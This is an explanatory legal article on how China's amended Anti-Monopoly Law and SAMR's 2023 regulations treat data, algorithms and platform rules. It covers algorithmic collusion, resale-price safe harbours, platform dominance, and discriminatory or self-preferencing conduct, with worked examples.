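# China's 2023 antitrust regulations on data, algorithms and platform rules

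## The 2022 law and the regulations that apply it

The Anti-Monopoly Law (AML) is China's general competition statute. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, passed it in August 2007 and amended it on 24 June 2022. The amended text took effect on 1 August 2022 and was the first to mention data, algorithms and platform rules. In 2023 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's national competition authority, issued regulations on applying the law to mergers, dominant companies, intellectual property and agreements between companies. Each of these regulations has clauses about digital technology, and most of those clauses concern online platforms. Platforms are businesses, such as Alibaba's shopping sites or the food-delivery service Meituan, that bring merchants and customers together and set the rules for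 their transactions.

The Shenzhen Stock Exchange's collection of competition rules, *公平竞争相关法律法规政策*, includes the Chinese text of the AML. The law prohibits three kinds of conduct by companies. The first is making monopoly agreements, which are agreements, decisions or concerted conduct that exclude or restrict competition. The second is abusing a dominant position, which is the power to control price, quantity or other terms in a market or to hinder others from entering it. The third is carrying out a concentration (a merger or another deal that gives one company control of, or decisive influence over, another) that SAMR blocks because it restricts or may restrict competition. The law also covers the abuse of intellectual property rights to restrict competition, but not their ordinary use.

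SAMR enforces the law and its regulations. Its officers can inspect premises, question staff, copy records and check bank accounts, and SAMR can fine a company and order it to stop illegal conduct. Provincial market regulators handle many cases under SAMR's authority. Under its 2023 regulation on monopoly agreements (*禁止垄断协议规定*), SAMR itself handles cases that cross provincial borders, are complex or matter nationally, along with any others it thinks it should handle directly.

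SAMR has the rank of a ministry, which determines the legal weight of the documents it issues. Under China's Legislation Law, statutes such as the AML rank above the administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government's cabinet), which rank above the rules of ministries and agencies of the same level. SAMR classified its dominance regulation as one of these "departmental rules" in *关于《禁止滥用市场支配地位行为规定（征求意见稿）》的起草说明* (2022), the drafting note to the first version. Such a rule binds companies, but it may only carry out what a statute or an act of the State Council already provides, and may not add duties that neither supports. Guidelines rank lower still. They set out how the authority understands the law, and a company does not break the law merely by departing from them.

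The statute's language on technology is in two sentences. Article 9 bars any company from using "data and algorithms, technology, capital advantages, platform rules and the like" to engage in any monopolistic conduct "prohibited by this Law". The second paragraph of Article 22 applies only to companies with a dominant position, which may not use "data and algorithms, technology, platform rules and the like" to commit the abuses "specified in the preceding paragraph". Article 22 omits capital advantages, but this probably matters little in practice, since Article 9 also binds dominant companies and both lists end with "and the like".

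### From the 2021 guidelines to the 2023 regulations

The wording is older than the amendment. On 7 February 2021 the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission (2021), the body that coordinates competition policy, issued guidelines for the platform economy after a public consultation in November 2020. The law firm Slaughter and May described them as the first of their kind in China. They take the existing framework of the AML, declare that it applies to platforms like anyone else, and then go through the violations one by one with examples of how a platform might commit each. Competitors might exchange prices through a platform, or coordinate through data and algorithms. A dominant platform might enforce exclusivity by pushing a merchant's shop down the search results, or use an algorithm to charge customers different prices according to what they can pay. (The article numbers in these guidelines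 are those of the old AML. Its Articles 13 and 14, on agreements between competitors and agreements along a supply chain, are now Articles 17 and 18.)

The 2021 references to data and algorithms were illustrations in a non-binding text. In March 2022, in a joint opinion on building a unified national market, the ruling party's Central Committee and the State Council called for an end to platform companies' "data monopolies" and for measures against the use of data, algorithms and technical means to restrict competition. The legislature amended the AML three months later.

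According to its drafting note, SAMR began revising the dominance regulation in September 2021, before the amendment passed. On 27 June 2022, three days after the vote, it published drafts of six regulations for comment. The final versions took nearly nine months, according to *《禁止滥用市场支配地位行为规定》正式稿修订要点简析* (2023), the law firm Han Kun's commentary on the dominance regulation. SAMR published four of the six on 24 March 2023. It held back the drafts on intellectual property and on the turnover thresholds above which companies must notify a merger. Wolters Kluwer's *SAMR Enacts Final Implementing Regulations for Amended Anti-Monopoly Law* (2023), a post on the publisher's competition law blog, suggests that SAMR did so because it could not decide either matter alone, as the first touched the work of the intellectual property regulator and the second needed the State Council. The intellectual property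 regulation followed that summer and the thresholds in January 2024.

| Regulation | Subject | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements Provisions (SAMR Order No. 65) | Monopoly agreements | 15 April 2023, amended from 1 February 2026 |
| Dominance Provisions (SAMR Order No. 66) | Abuse of a dominant position | 15 April 2023 |
| Merger Provisions | Review of concentrations | 15 April 2023 |
| IP Provisions (SAMR Order No. 79) | Use of intellectual property rights to exclude or restrict competition | 1 August 2023 |

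The fourth regulation of March 2023 concerns government bodies that abuse their administrative power to restrict competition. SAMR replaced it with a revised version in force from 1 February 2026, according to MLex's *China antitrust regulator releases revised rules prohibiting abuse of administrative power* (2025).

Despite the long wait, SAMR's four regulations of March 2023 were largely in line with the drafts, according to the Wolters Kluwer post. Most of the notable changes were deletions. SAMR dropped, for example, a market-share exemption for resale price agreements and an express ban on platforms favouring their own products.

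### What the technical-means clause requires

Several of the regulations repeat the statutory language in a technical-means clause, which forbids companies to use data and algorithms, technology or platform rules to commit a violation that other articles define. In the Dominance Provisions, this clause implements the second paragraph of Article 22. The AML's chapter on agreements has no such paragraph, so the corresponding clauses in the Agreements Provisions rest on the general sentence in Article 9.

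The clause gives an open list of means but relies on other provisions to define the violations. A case against a platform that demotes merchants for selling elsewhere therefore requires the same proof as any other exclusive dealing case. SAMR must define the market, show that the platform is dominant in it, and show that the platform restricted merchants to dealing with it alone. It must also address any justification the platform offers and the effect on competition. The ranking algorithm is evidence of how the platform enforced the restriction, but it cannot substitute for proof of dominance. Similarly, two competing shops that run similar pricing software do not commit a violation by doing so unless there is an agreement or concerted conduct.

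On one view, the clause only declares law that already applied. The Wolters Kluwer post supports this view, at least for the regulations as a whole. It says they do not go significantly beyond the amended AML and SAMR's earlier rules, and it calls SAMR's approach conservative. SAMR's own drafting note presents the clause as a step to implement the amended statute. In the preface to *网络安全、数据治理与反垄断合集（下篇）* (2023), a collection of articles, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons wrote that the amendment made explicit the ban on using algorithms, data or platform rules. This is consistent with the view that the clause adds no new law, but the preface does not argue for it.

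Past enforcement is better evidence than any of these. SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 and Meituan 3.44 billion yuan in October 2021, both for making merchants choose between the company's platform and its rivals. Slaughter and May's *中国反垄断法发展动态* (2026), a guide to Chinese competition law, treats these as the leading cases against large technology companies. SAMR decided both cases before the law contained either of its sentences on data and algorithms.

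The other answer is that the clause widens enforcement in practice, whatever it does on paper. The main argument for this also comes from the Wolters Kluwer post. SAMR deleted the express ban on self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products over those of merchants who sell on it, but kept the technical-means clause, which the post suggests could be read as covering that conduct. The post also takes the added language across the regulations as a sign that SAMR was still interested in platforms. The post can support both answers because a clause that adds little to the law can still give officials a provision to cite.

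Article 22 lists six abuses and adds a seventh item for any others that the enforcement authority identifies. SAMR could treat self-preferencing as a listed abuse, such as unequal treatment of merchants in the same position, or use the seventh item. Either way, it would still have to prove dominance. The clause might make officials more willing to open such a case, and they also seem to use it to describe enforcement priorities. Yuan (2026) reported in *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* that in December 2026 Wang Shizhong, the head of SAMR's competition coordination department, promised action against monopolistic conduct by platforms in almost the exact words of Article 9. It is harder to tell whether the clause has changed the outcome of any case. The most relevant case is SAMR's 2026 penalty against the travel platform Trip.com.

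A comparison with other rules supports the view that the technical-means clause only restates existing law. China's rules on pricing by internet platforms, in force since April 2026, cover several of the same practices, including automatic price matching and discrimination by algorithm. Slaughter and May expects those rules to make enforcement easier because SAMR need not prove dominance, an agreement or an effect on competition. The technical-means clause does not remove any of these requirements.

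### Defining a market for a platform

A company can be dominant only within a particular market, so a finding of dominance depends heavily on how SAMR defines that market. SAMR generally considers which other products customers would switch to and, in some cases, which other suppliers could quickly enter the market. This test is harder to apply to platforms because they serve at least two groups at once and often charge only one of them.

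Under both the Agreements Provisions and the Dominance Provisions, SAMR can define a platform's market in three ways. It can use the service on one side of the platform, such as what a delivery app sells to restaurants, treat the whole platform as one market, or define a separate market for each side and consider how they affect each other. The Anti-Monopoly Commission set out the same options in 2021, but allowed a whole-platform market only where network effects across the platform put enough competitive pressure on the operator. Han Kun lists the whole-platform market as an option in the 2023 text without mentioning that condition, and the Wolters Kluwer post calls the new guidance quite open-ended.

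The choice of market definition can decide who bears the burden of proof. Under Article 24 of the AML, SAMR may presume that a company is dominant if it holds at least half of the market. The threshold is two thirds for two companies together and three quarters for three, but the presumption does not apply to any company in such a group whose own share is below a tenth. Suppose a delivery app collects 55% of what restaurants pay for online ordering services, but accounts for only 40% of a broader market that covers every side of delivery platforms. If the narrower market is used, the app has to disprove its dominance, but if the broader one is used, SAMR has to prove dominance from other factors, such as the app's control over traffic and data.

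A company can rebut the presumption of dominance even with a very high market share. In *Qihoo v. Tencent* (2014), a dispute between two software companies, the Supreme People's Court found that Tencent was not dominant in instant messaging, even though it had more than 80% of the market, because the market was changing fast, entry was easy and strong competitors existed.

### Fines

The AML sets the same penalties for abuse of dominance and for a monopoly agreement that the parties have carried out. SAMR confiscates the unlawful gains and fines the company 1% to 10% of its sales in the previous year. In setting the fine, SAMR must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and what the company did to undo the consequences. If the violation is especially serious, its impact especially bad and its consequences especially grave, Article 63 lets SAMR multiply the fine by two to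 five.

For a platform with annual sales of 20 billion yuan, the ordinary fine is between 200 million and 2 billion yuan. If SAMR set the fine at 4% of sales, or 800 million yuan, applying Article 63 would raise it to between 1.6 billion and 4 billion yuan. The theoretical maximum is five times the 10% fine, or 10 billion yuan, which is half the platform's annual sales.

Regulators can fine each party to an anticompetitive agreement up to 3 million yuan if the agreement was never carried out, and can fine an executive personally responsible for an agreement up to 1 million yuan. The fine for an unlawful merger is up to 10% of sales if the merger restricts or may restrict competition, and up to 5 million yuan if it does not. Companies that suffer losses can also sue for damages.

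SAMR has wide discretion within these ranges. According to Yuan, it announced plans in December 2026 to write penalty standards for monopoly cases so that similar cases receive similar fines.

The amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids some of the same uses of data, algorithms, technology and platform rules. SAMR can apply it more easily than the AML, without having to show that a company is dominant, but the maximum fine is 5 million yuan. For a company the size of Alibaba, only the AML's percentage-based fines are a serious deterrent.

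### The compliance guidelines of 2026

The newest official text on platforms is SAMR's antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms (*互联网平台反垄断合规指引*). SAMR published a draft on 15 November 2025. According to Cheng (2025), *China issues draft antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms*, SAMR said at the time that the guidelines aimed to promote innovation and healthy development rather than impose binding obligations.

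SAMR most likely settled the final version in January 2026 and published it on 13 February. Slaughter and May dates it to January, while Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) reports that SAMR issued it on 13 February. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation adopted guidelines on anti-monopoly compliance* (2026) lists a drafting step on 28 January and adoption on 13 February. The final version defines platforms more broadly than the draft and extends some obligations to the merchants on them, according to Li's *China clarifies antitrust expectations for tech platforms in new guidelines* (2026).

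Under Article 37, the guidelines are general guidance and are not binding. Article 5 repeats the ban in Article 9 of the AML, including its reference to capital advantages. Most of the rest is practical. SAMR gives eight examples of risky conduct, from collusion through algorithms to demands for the lowest price on the internet. It also recommends that platforms screen their pricing, ranking and recommendation systems, correct problems and keep audit records.

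Ignoring this advice is not an offence, but following it may help a platform that comes under investigation. Under Article 30, the platform can apply for lenient treatment based on its compliance system, and SAMR may consider whether the company really built and used one.

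## Agreements made through algorithms, data or platform rules

The rules on monopoly agreements apply to companies of any size, because an agreement can be unlawful even if no party to it is dominant. Article 5 of the Agreements Provisions covers agreements and decisions, whether written, oral or in another form. It also covers concerted conduct, where companies coordinate their behaviour in substance without an explicit agreement. Pricing software mostly raises questions about concerted conduct, since two companies' programs may keep their prices in line without any explicit agreement between the companies.

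Under Article 6, officials deciding whether companies acted in concert must consider four factors: whether the companies behaved alike, whether they communicated their intentions or exchanged information, whether they can reasonably explain the similarity, and the market's structure, state of competition and recent changes. If two petrol stations on the same road raised their prices by the same amount on the same morning, a rise in the wholesale price the night before would be a reasonable explanation. But SAMR could infer concerted conduct if costs had not changed and the owners had exchanged messages the previous evening.

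The article does not rank these factors or make any of them a condition. Han Kun's side-by-side comparison, *《禁止垄断协议规定》修订对比（2023年正式版与2022年修订版对比）*, shows that SAMR kept them unchanged from its earlier interim rules. SAMR added nothing about algorithms.

### Prices, markets and technical means

Article 8 bars competitors from agreeing to fix or change prices. The interim rules already banned agreements to use a standard formula for calculating prices, and in 2023 SAMR extended the ban to agreements to use algorithms or platform rules for this purpose. Competitors can therefore break the rule by agreeing on how to calculate prices, even if they never discuss a specific price.

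The article also covers potential competitors. SAMR's June 2022 draft defined these as companies with both a plan and a feasible way to enter the market within a certain period, but the final text refers only to companies that may enter. The law firm CMS, in *SAMR - New Rules on the Prohibition of Monopoly Agreements* (2023), concludes that a company can now count as a competitor whether or not it plans to enter. For example, a travel search site that could start selling hotel rooms might qualify.

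Article 10 forbids competitors from dividing markets, and its second paragraph applies this ban to data, technology and services. Two data brokers would break it by agreeing that one will sell location data only to banks and the other only to retailers. The 2022 draft covered data only as a kind of raw material that a company needs for its business. The final text no longer requires that the company need the data, and it expressly covers sales as well as purchases.

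Two articles of the regulation restrict how companies use data and algorithms, technology and platform rules. Article 13 forbids competitors to use them to reach any agreement covered by Articles 8 to 12, including agreements on output limits, restrictions on new technology and joint boycotts. It lists communicating intentions, exchanging sensitive information and coordinating behaviour as ways of reaching such agreements. Article 15 forbids companies to use the same means to fix resale prices or set minimums for them, for example by unifying prices, limiting them or setting them automatically.

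The 2022 draft listed "algorithm" alongside written and oral as a form that an agreement could take. It also had one general clause that followed the wording of Article 9 of the AML, including the reference to capital advantages. SAMR explained in its drafting note that the new language on digital means would adapt the regulation to the digital economy. In the final version, SAMR deleted "algorithm" from the forms of agreement, replaced the general clause with Articles 13 and 15, and left out capital advantages.

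Lawyers paid little attention to these changes. Han Kun's commentary on the final text, *《禁止垄断协议规定》正式稿修订要点简析* (2023), concentrates on resale prices, hub-and-spoke agreements and procedure, and does not discuss them. CMS presents the digital clauses as a sign of growing attention to the sector, but its examples are clear-cut cases, such as competitors agreeing to use the same pricing algorithm.

The lawyers are probably right not to dwell on the change in most cases. The list of forms in Article 5 is open, so an agreement written into software still counts, and capital advantages remain in Article 9 of the AML. But with "algorithm" deleted, an official can no longer argue, as the draft would have allowed, that two interacting programs were themselves the agreement. The official has to find an agreement or concerted conduct between the companies that run them.

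### Organising and helping other companies' agreements

A company can also be liable for an agreement to which it is not a party. Article 19 of the AML forbids companies to organise others' monopoly agreements or give them substantial help, and Article 18 of the Agreements Provisions defines both. A company organises an agreement if it has a decisive or leading role in who takes part, what they agree or how they carry it out. It also organises an agreement if it is the hub in a hub-and-spoke agreement, meaning that it signs agreements with several trading partners who compete with each other, and they reach a monopoly agreement by communicating or exchanging information through it. Substantial help means necessary support, conditions that are key to making the agreement possible, or other important help.

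SAMR broadened both definitions after the draft by deleting some of their conditions. The draft covered a hub only if it "intentionally" let its trading partners communicate, and it counted support as substantial only if the support had a causal link to the harm to competition and a marked effect. CMS concludes from the deletions that the hub's intention no longer matters and that officials have more flexibility. That seems right, though officials must still prove that the trading partners reached a monopoly agreement. An organiser or helper faces the same range of fines as the parties to the agreement.

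### Rivals with the same pricing tool

If three hotels in one town agree to set their room rates with the same program, Article 8 covers the agreement directly. The hotels have agreed on an algorithm for calculating prices, so SAMR need not show that they agreed on a rate or that their rates were equal. The 2026 compliance guidelines give a similar example, in which two competing platforms collude through an algorithm to unify their pricing mechanisms and commission rates.

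Hotels that split the cost of a program, but enter their own targets and keep their data from each other, have a decent argument that they have not agreed to fix or change prices. For a violation involving prices, the final Article 8 requires such an agreement, whereas the 2022 draft forbade agreements that concerned prices. The hotels could also seek an exemption under Article 20 of the AML. Officials would then consider whether the agreement was necessary for the benefit claimed and whether consumers shared in that benefit.

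Now suppose the hotels never speak to each other. Each buys the program separately, and the vendor uses every customer's bookings and planned rates to produce the recommendations it sends to all of them. The outcome would probably depend on what the hotels knew. If the vendor advertised that its recommendations drew on rivals' private data, each hotel knowingly exchanged sensitive information with its competitors. Together with similar rates, that would make a strong case for concerted conduct. If the hotels had no idea that the vendor pooled the data, SAMR could show that they behaved similarly but would struggle to show that they exchanged information.

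The vendor's liability depends on the same evidence. Because SAMR deleted the word "intentionally", the vendor cannot avoid liability by saying that it never meant to help a cartel. But it is not liable for organising a monopoly agreement if the hotels never reached one.

In its compliance guidelines, SAMR lists shared data pools, cloud storage and artificial intelligence among the channels through which competing platforms might exchange sensitive information. It wants platforms to screen for problems such as uniform price recommendations and "strategic algorithm sharing". In its hub-and-spoke example, a platform signs near-identical price-adjustment agreements with competing merchants and, while doing so, gets them to communicate and exchange sensitive information, after which their prices match. These merchants have more contact than the hotels had.

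In *平台经济语境下轴辐协议的反垄断规制*, Zhang Sihan (2024) argues that fare agreements on ride-hailing platforms are a special kind of hub-and-spoke collusion, because the platform uses one algorithm to agree fares with each driver and the drivers thereby stop competing with each other on price. This is harder to accept than the hotel case, because hotels set their own rates before they buy the software, whereas drivers on many ride-hailing services never set fares. It is therefore debatable whether the drivers are competitors who coordinate or suppliers to a single service.

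### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In the hardest case, the competitors have no contact, even through a vendor. Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them 60 yuan. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. At 100 yuan, each shop earns 2,000 yuan a day. A shop that cuts its price to 95 yuan takes every customer and earns 3,500 yuan that day. If the rival then drops to 70 yuan and the first shop has to match it, each earns only 500 yuan a day. Over a week, holding the price at 100 yuan earns 14,000 yuan and undercutting earns 6,500. Two self-learning programs that test prices and record the profits can therefore settle at 100 yuan, though nobody programmed them to cooperate.

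Lawyers call it tacit collusion when algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without communication. Zhao Xiaomeng (2024), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion and Antitrust Regulation*, accepts that economists have shown this can happen. The dispute is over whether it counts as a monopoly agreement.

The argument for liability starts from the definition of concerted conduct, which does not require an explicit agreement. Nobody contests this.

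The argument must then assume that contact between the companies is also unnecessary. The wording partly supports this. Article 6 makes communication a factor to consider rather than a condition, and Article 13 lists coordinated behaviour alongside communication and information exchange, as though it were a separate way to reach an agreement. The best evidence against it is the 2021 platform guidelines, which excluded parallel behaviour, such as price-following, that companies decide on independently. In *Digital Economy & Platform Companies*, written before the 2022 amendment, the law firm Zhong Lun took this to mean that coordination through algorithms still requires communication between the parties. SAMR did not repeat the exception in its 2026 compliance guidelines, but those are advice on avoiding risk, so the omission is weak evidence that its view has changed.

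Another premise is that the shops' prices are coordinated, not just similar. In *算法共谋主观联系标准构建*, Su Xinjian and Shen Yunfeng (2024) offer a theory of how they could be. They say companies used to depend directly on each other's decisions, but now their algorithms interact while people control the algorithms. Su and Shen would treat that control and interaction together as the required link between the companies. Zhao replies that tacit collusion lies between independent behaviour and a monopoly agreement, and that high prices alone do not make it a monopoly agreement. In Zhao's view, algorithms make tacit collusion easier without changing how it works, so the law should step in only where there are additional factors and should not widen the concept of an agreement.

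SAMR must also attribute the program's behaviour to the company. This is the easiest of the contested premises to defend, because the company chose the program, set it to maximise profit, keeps the money and can switch it off. But a company can be responsible for its price without having a shared understanding with a rival, so Su and Shen's theory has to explain how one leads to the other.

Finally, the shops must lack a reasonable explanation for their matching prices. Each can say that its program tracks public prices and sets the most profitable price in response, as a shopkeeper might after checking the shop across the street. SAMR could answer that the price holds only because each program has learned that the other will punish a departure from it. But the same is true of two cautious shopkeepers, whose prices would be lawful on the ordinary reading of the 2021 exception.

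The case against liability is stronger on the present text. The main question is whether "coordinated" describes the outcome of an interaction or requires some understanding between companies, and the deletion of "algorithm" from Article 5 slightly favours requiring an understanding. Further evidence could reverse the result, such as internal documents showing that engineers designed the program to punish price cuts and that managers counted on the rival's program to do the same.

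Gao Jiancheng (2024), in *算法共谋的反垄断法规制挑战与对策*, proposes applying the rules on agreements where companies have communicated and clearly agreed. Where officials cannot prove this, they would treat the companies as jointly dominant and their use of algorithms as an abuse. SAMR would then not have to prove an agreement, but it would have to prove joint dominance and an abuse, so it could not use this approach against two small kettle shops in a crowded market.

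The 2026 pricing rules for platforms do not clearly fill the gap either. Article 16 forbids platforms and their merchants from using platform rules, data or algorithms to collude to manipulate prices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour*. The article applies under the Price Law, but officials still have to establish that there was collusion.

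Recent cases offer little guidance. SAMR's Trip.com decision of July 2026 involved algorithms and an automatic price-adjustment tool, but Slaughter and May reports that SAMR treated the conduct as abuse of dominance. The news site 环球网 reports that the horizontal agreement cases in the courts' 2025 selection of model antitrust judgments concern cement, concrete, camphor and formaldehyde.

### Automated resale prices and the safe harbour

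A supplier can use software as easily as a price list to control what shops charge. Article 14 forbids agreements that fix resale prices or set minimum resale prices, unless the company proves that they do not restrict competition. The safe harbour is a separate defence, based on size. SAMR took more than three years to settle the limits of this defence.

| Version | Resale price limits | Other vertical agreements |
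|---|---|---|
| June 2022 draft | Share under 15% | Share under 15% |
| 2023 regulation | No figure | No figure |
| June 2025 draft | Share under 5%, sales in the market up to 100 million yuan | Share under 15%, sales in the market up to 300 million yuan |
| December 2025 amendment | Share under 5%, sales of the products covered under 100 million yuan | Share under 15%, no sales limit |

Han Kun took the lack of a market-share figure in the 2023 regulation as a sign that setting a single figure was premature. In its June 2025 drafting note, SAMR confirmed that the safe harbour's scope and limits had been seriously disputed, and added that foreign rules differed. SAMR first proposed sales limits for both kinds of agreement in the draft it published with that note. It published the final amendment on 19 December 2025, according to CMS's *SAMR Issues Amended Provisions Defining Safe Harbour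 Thresholds*. The amendment put new procedural rules in Articles 18 and 19, so the 2023 regulation's articles from 18 onwards are probably now numbered two higher.

The supplier and its trading partners must each stay within the limits in every year of the agreement. If several trading partners operate in the same market, officials add their shares and sales together. A company under investigation must apply for the safe harbor and supply evidence, as Goldstein, Xu and Amato explain in *China Specifies Safe Harbor Provision for Certain Vertical Agreements* (2026). Officials may then drop the case, but can reopen it if the information was false or circumstances change materially. A company that qualifies is not immune. Jones Day's *China's Safe Harbor for Vertical Monopoly Agreements Finally Lands* describes the effect as shifting the burden of proof to the authority or a private plaintiff,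 who must then show harm to competition.

These conditions do not exclude automated pricing. Article 15 describes means of reaching an Article 14 agreement, so the limits for resale prices apply whether the supplier sends an email or controls the shop's prices directly. In practice the protection is narrow, because automation is most useful to suppliers that sell through many shops, and these suppliers are also the most likely to exceed the limits. For example, a knife maker with 3% of its market might use software to set prices in 60 online shops, each selling 2 million yuan of its knives a year. Combined sales would be 120 million yuan, so the agreement would not qualify. With 40 shops, the total would be 80 million yuan and the agreement would qualify, provided that the shops' combined market share was also under 5%.

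The safe harbour also does not protect horizontal agreements. If the knife maker's software passes one shop's planned discounts to another and the shops coordinate their prices as a result, SAMR can treat the maker as the hub of an agreement between competitors.

In the compliance guidelines, SAMR warns that a platform without a dominant position may make a monopoly agreement by requiring merchants to offer it terms at least as good as those on rival platforms. Such a best-price clause limits what merchants charge elsewhere but does not fix their resale price. If SAMR accepts that distinction, the 15% limit would apply, which is much more generous to a small platform.

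### Leniency and commitments

Companies that report an agreement and supply important evidence can receive lower fines. Under Article 47 of the Agreements Provisions, the first applicant can escape punishment or have its fine reduced by at least 80%. The second can receive a reduction of 30% to 50%, and the third 20% to 30%. Companies must apply before the authority notifies them of the penalty it intends to impose, and their evidence must be new to the authority and crucial to opening or proving the case.

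The draft offered leniency only to companies that took part in the agreement. The final text extends it to organisers and helpers, and to managers personally responsible for an agreement, whose fines can be halved or cancelled. This could matter in software cases, because the vendor in the hotel example holds the records of whose data went into which recommendation. But a company that played the main role in forming the agreement, forced others into it or stopped them from leaving cannot escape punishment entirely, so a vendor that built the scheme could get only a reduction.

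Companies under investigation can also ask officials to suspend the case by offering commitments, which are promises to undo the effects of their conduct. Article 32 forbids officials to accept commitments if they suspect an agreement on prices, output or the division of markets. The article cites Articles 8 to 10 and not Article 13, but an algorithmic price agreement is still an Article 8 agreement, so competitors suspected of making one cannot end the case by promising to rewrite the software. Companies suspected of a joint boycott or automated resale pricing can still offer commitments until officials have verified the facts and concluded that a monopoly agreement exists.

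## Abuse of dominance through technology and platform rules

A dominant travel site needs a justification for requiring hotels to list nowhere else, but the same requirement from a small site is not an abuse of dominance because the site does not hold a dominant position.

### When a platform is dominant

Once SAMR has defined the market, it applies the general factors in Articles 7 to 11 of the Dominance Provisions. These include the company's market share, its financial and technical resources, how far its trading partners depend on it, and how hard it is for others to enter the market.

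Article 12 adds factors for assessing whether a platform is dominant. One is network effects, which make a platform more useful as more people join. On a travel platform, for example, more travellers attract more hotels, which attract more travellers. Another is lock-in, as when a restaurant would lose its reviews by moving to a different app. SAMR can also consider a platform's ability to control traffic, meaning which merchants customers see, and to obtain and process data. The article gives none of these factors a fixed weight.

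According to a comparison by the law firm HSF Kramer, the 2023 regulations added the value and number of transactions and the control of traffic to the earlier interim rules, which already mentioned network effects, lock-in and data. In its drafting note, SAMR said it based the additions of transaction value and traffic control on its enforcement experience. Transaction value is useful because revenue can understate the importance of a platform that serves one side for free. SAMR's 2026 compliance guidelines also list active users, clicks and time spent as ways to measure market share. An app with 30% of a market's revenue but 60% of its usage time could therefore face a dispute over which measure to use.

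### Abuses with digital wording

Article 15 forbids a dominant company from selling below cost without justification. The main test is whether the price is below average variable cost, the part of the cost per unit that changes with output. For platforms, officials may also consider how costs on the different sides are linked. Suppose a delivery app charges a diner 1 yuan for a delivery that costs it 6 yuan, and collects 7 yuan in commission from the restaurant. The diner's price is below cost, but the app earns 8 yuan on the order and spends 6. The June 2022 draft required officials to look at free and paid products together, but only where a platform offered something for free. The final rule covers any pricing across sides, but officials do not have to consider the link.

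A company can justify a temporary low price as a promotion for a new product. SAMR's compliance guidelines describe an example of a violation in which a platform subsidises merchants for much longer than is usual in business, then raises its fees sharply once its rivals have left.

Under Article 16, refusal to deal includes denying others reasonable access to an essential facility. Officials must consider whether someone could build an alternative at reasonable cost, how much the company seeking access depends on the facility, and how sharing it would affect the owner. In the guidelines, SAMR applies this to data, models and application platforms, and lists blocking links as an example of refusal. The final regulation added a defence for platforms whose trading partners reject or break "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" platform rules. A dominant app store could use this defence to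 remove a developer who ignores its security rules, provided those rules are fair.

Article 17's ban on exclusive dealing covers indirect pressure. The draft referred to restrictions disguised as trading conditions, while the final text names penalties and incentives. Incentives are the more important addition, because a platform can present extra traffic for loyal merchants as an ordinary reward. After the draft, SAMR also added defences for exclusivity that is necessary to protect trade secrets or data security, or to maintain the platform's reasonable business model. The business-model defence could excuse many exclusive arrangements if officials read it generously, since almost any such arrangement helps a company's business model.

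Article 18 covers tying and other unreasonable terms. The final text mentions bundling through contract terms, pop-ups or compulsory steps that customers can hardly choose, change or refuse. A dominant booking app would probably break this rule if customers had to accept travel insurance to reach the payment page. Its operator could defend a compulsory step that was necessary to protect customers, such as an identity check, but that defence would not cover the insurance.

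Article 22 sets out general factors for judging these defences. Officials must consider whether a law provides for the conduct, whether the company needs it to operate normally and earn a normal return, and whether trading partners or consumers benefit. They must also weigh the conduct's effects on efficiency, investment, innovation and the public interest. SAMR added national security and cybersecurity to these factors after the draft.

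In its guidelines, SAMR says that copying rivals' practices, following consumer trends, keeping prices stable and preserving the platform's "ecosystem" are generally not justifications. A platform that relies on the business-model defence will therefore need to show why a specific restriction is necessary, because a general appeal to the health of the platform is unlikely to work.

### Charging a returning customer more

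Suppose a dominant hotel app offers the same room for the same night to three people. Lin is new and pays 360 yuan, after a 40-yuan discount on her first booking. Zhao, a returning user who often compares prices, pays 400 yuan. Sun, another returning user, pays 440 yuan because his history suggests he never looks elsewhere.

Article 19 forbids unequal treatment of customers whose conditions are the same. A sentence SAMR added after the draft provides that differences in lawfully obtained transaction data, personal preferences or buying habits do not make customers different, so the app would struggle to argue that Sun and Zhao are different kinds of customer. Differences in cost, credit or scale still count, so the app could give a better rate to a travel agency that books 500 rooms.

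The regulation allows offers for a new user's first transaction within a reasonable period. This can justify the 40 yuan difference between what Lin and Zhao pay, but not the further 40 yuan that Sun pays. The app could also defend random discounts if they followed fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory rules. That defence would fail if its algorithm gave fewer coupons to people like Sun, because the discounts would not be random.

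SAMR's guidelines describe the practice more directly than the regulation does. They warn dominant platforms against using purchase history, devices and habits to analyse customers' ability to pay, loyalty or price sensitivity, and then charging them differently. They also omit the word "lawfully" when saying that such differences between customers do not matter, so a platform cannot defend itself by showing that it obtained the data illegally.

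SAMR would find it harder to prove an effect on competition, which is part of the violation under the guidelines. Overcharging Sun does not obviously keep another hotel app out of the market, and might even send him to one. SAMR could argue that the app uses its profits from loyal customers to pay for discounts that draw new users away from rivals, but it would need evidence. The app's operator could reply under Article 22 that personalised prices make rooms cheaper for people like Zhao.

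### Favouring the platform's own products

Article 20 of the draft, which SAMR dropped, expressly banned self-preferencing. It would have barred a dominant platform that competed with its merchants from displaying or ranking its own goods first without justification, and from using merchants' non-public data to develop its own products or guide its own decisions. A platform could have defended its rankings by showing that they followed fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory rules. SAMR explained in the drafting note that the article drew on academic research and on foreign legislation and enforcement. It remains unclear why SAMR deleted it.

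If a dominant marketplace sold its own phone chargers, for example, the draft would have covered both putting them at the top of the search results and studying merchants' private sales figures to decide which models to copy.

Article 19 is a poor substitute because it concerns differences in how trading partners are treated, and a marketplace that sells the chargers itself is not its own trading partner. SAMR would have a better case if a subsidiary sold them through an ordinary merchant account. The article lists differences in terms such as prices, discounts, payment and after-sales service, but does not mention search rankings. The guidelines support a broader reading, since they include the use of different algorithms for merchants' marketing. Article 19 would still not cover copying a merchant's product, because that is not a difference in trading terms.

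The catch-all in Article 20 of the final regulation is more promising. It lets SAMR treat other conduct by a dominant company as an abuse if the conduct excludes or restricts competition, has no justification, and has a restrictive effect on the market. The deleted article did not expressly require proof of that effect. For the chargers, SAMR would now have to show something like a fall in rival merchants' sales that better or cheaper products did not explain. Article 20 gives this power to SAMR and does not mention provincial regulators.

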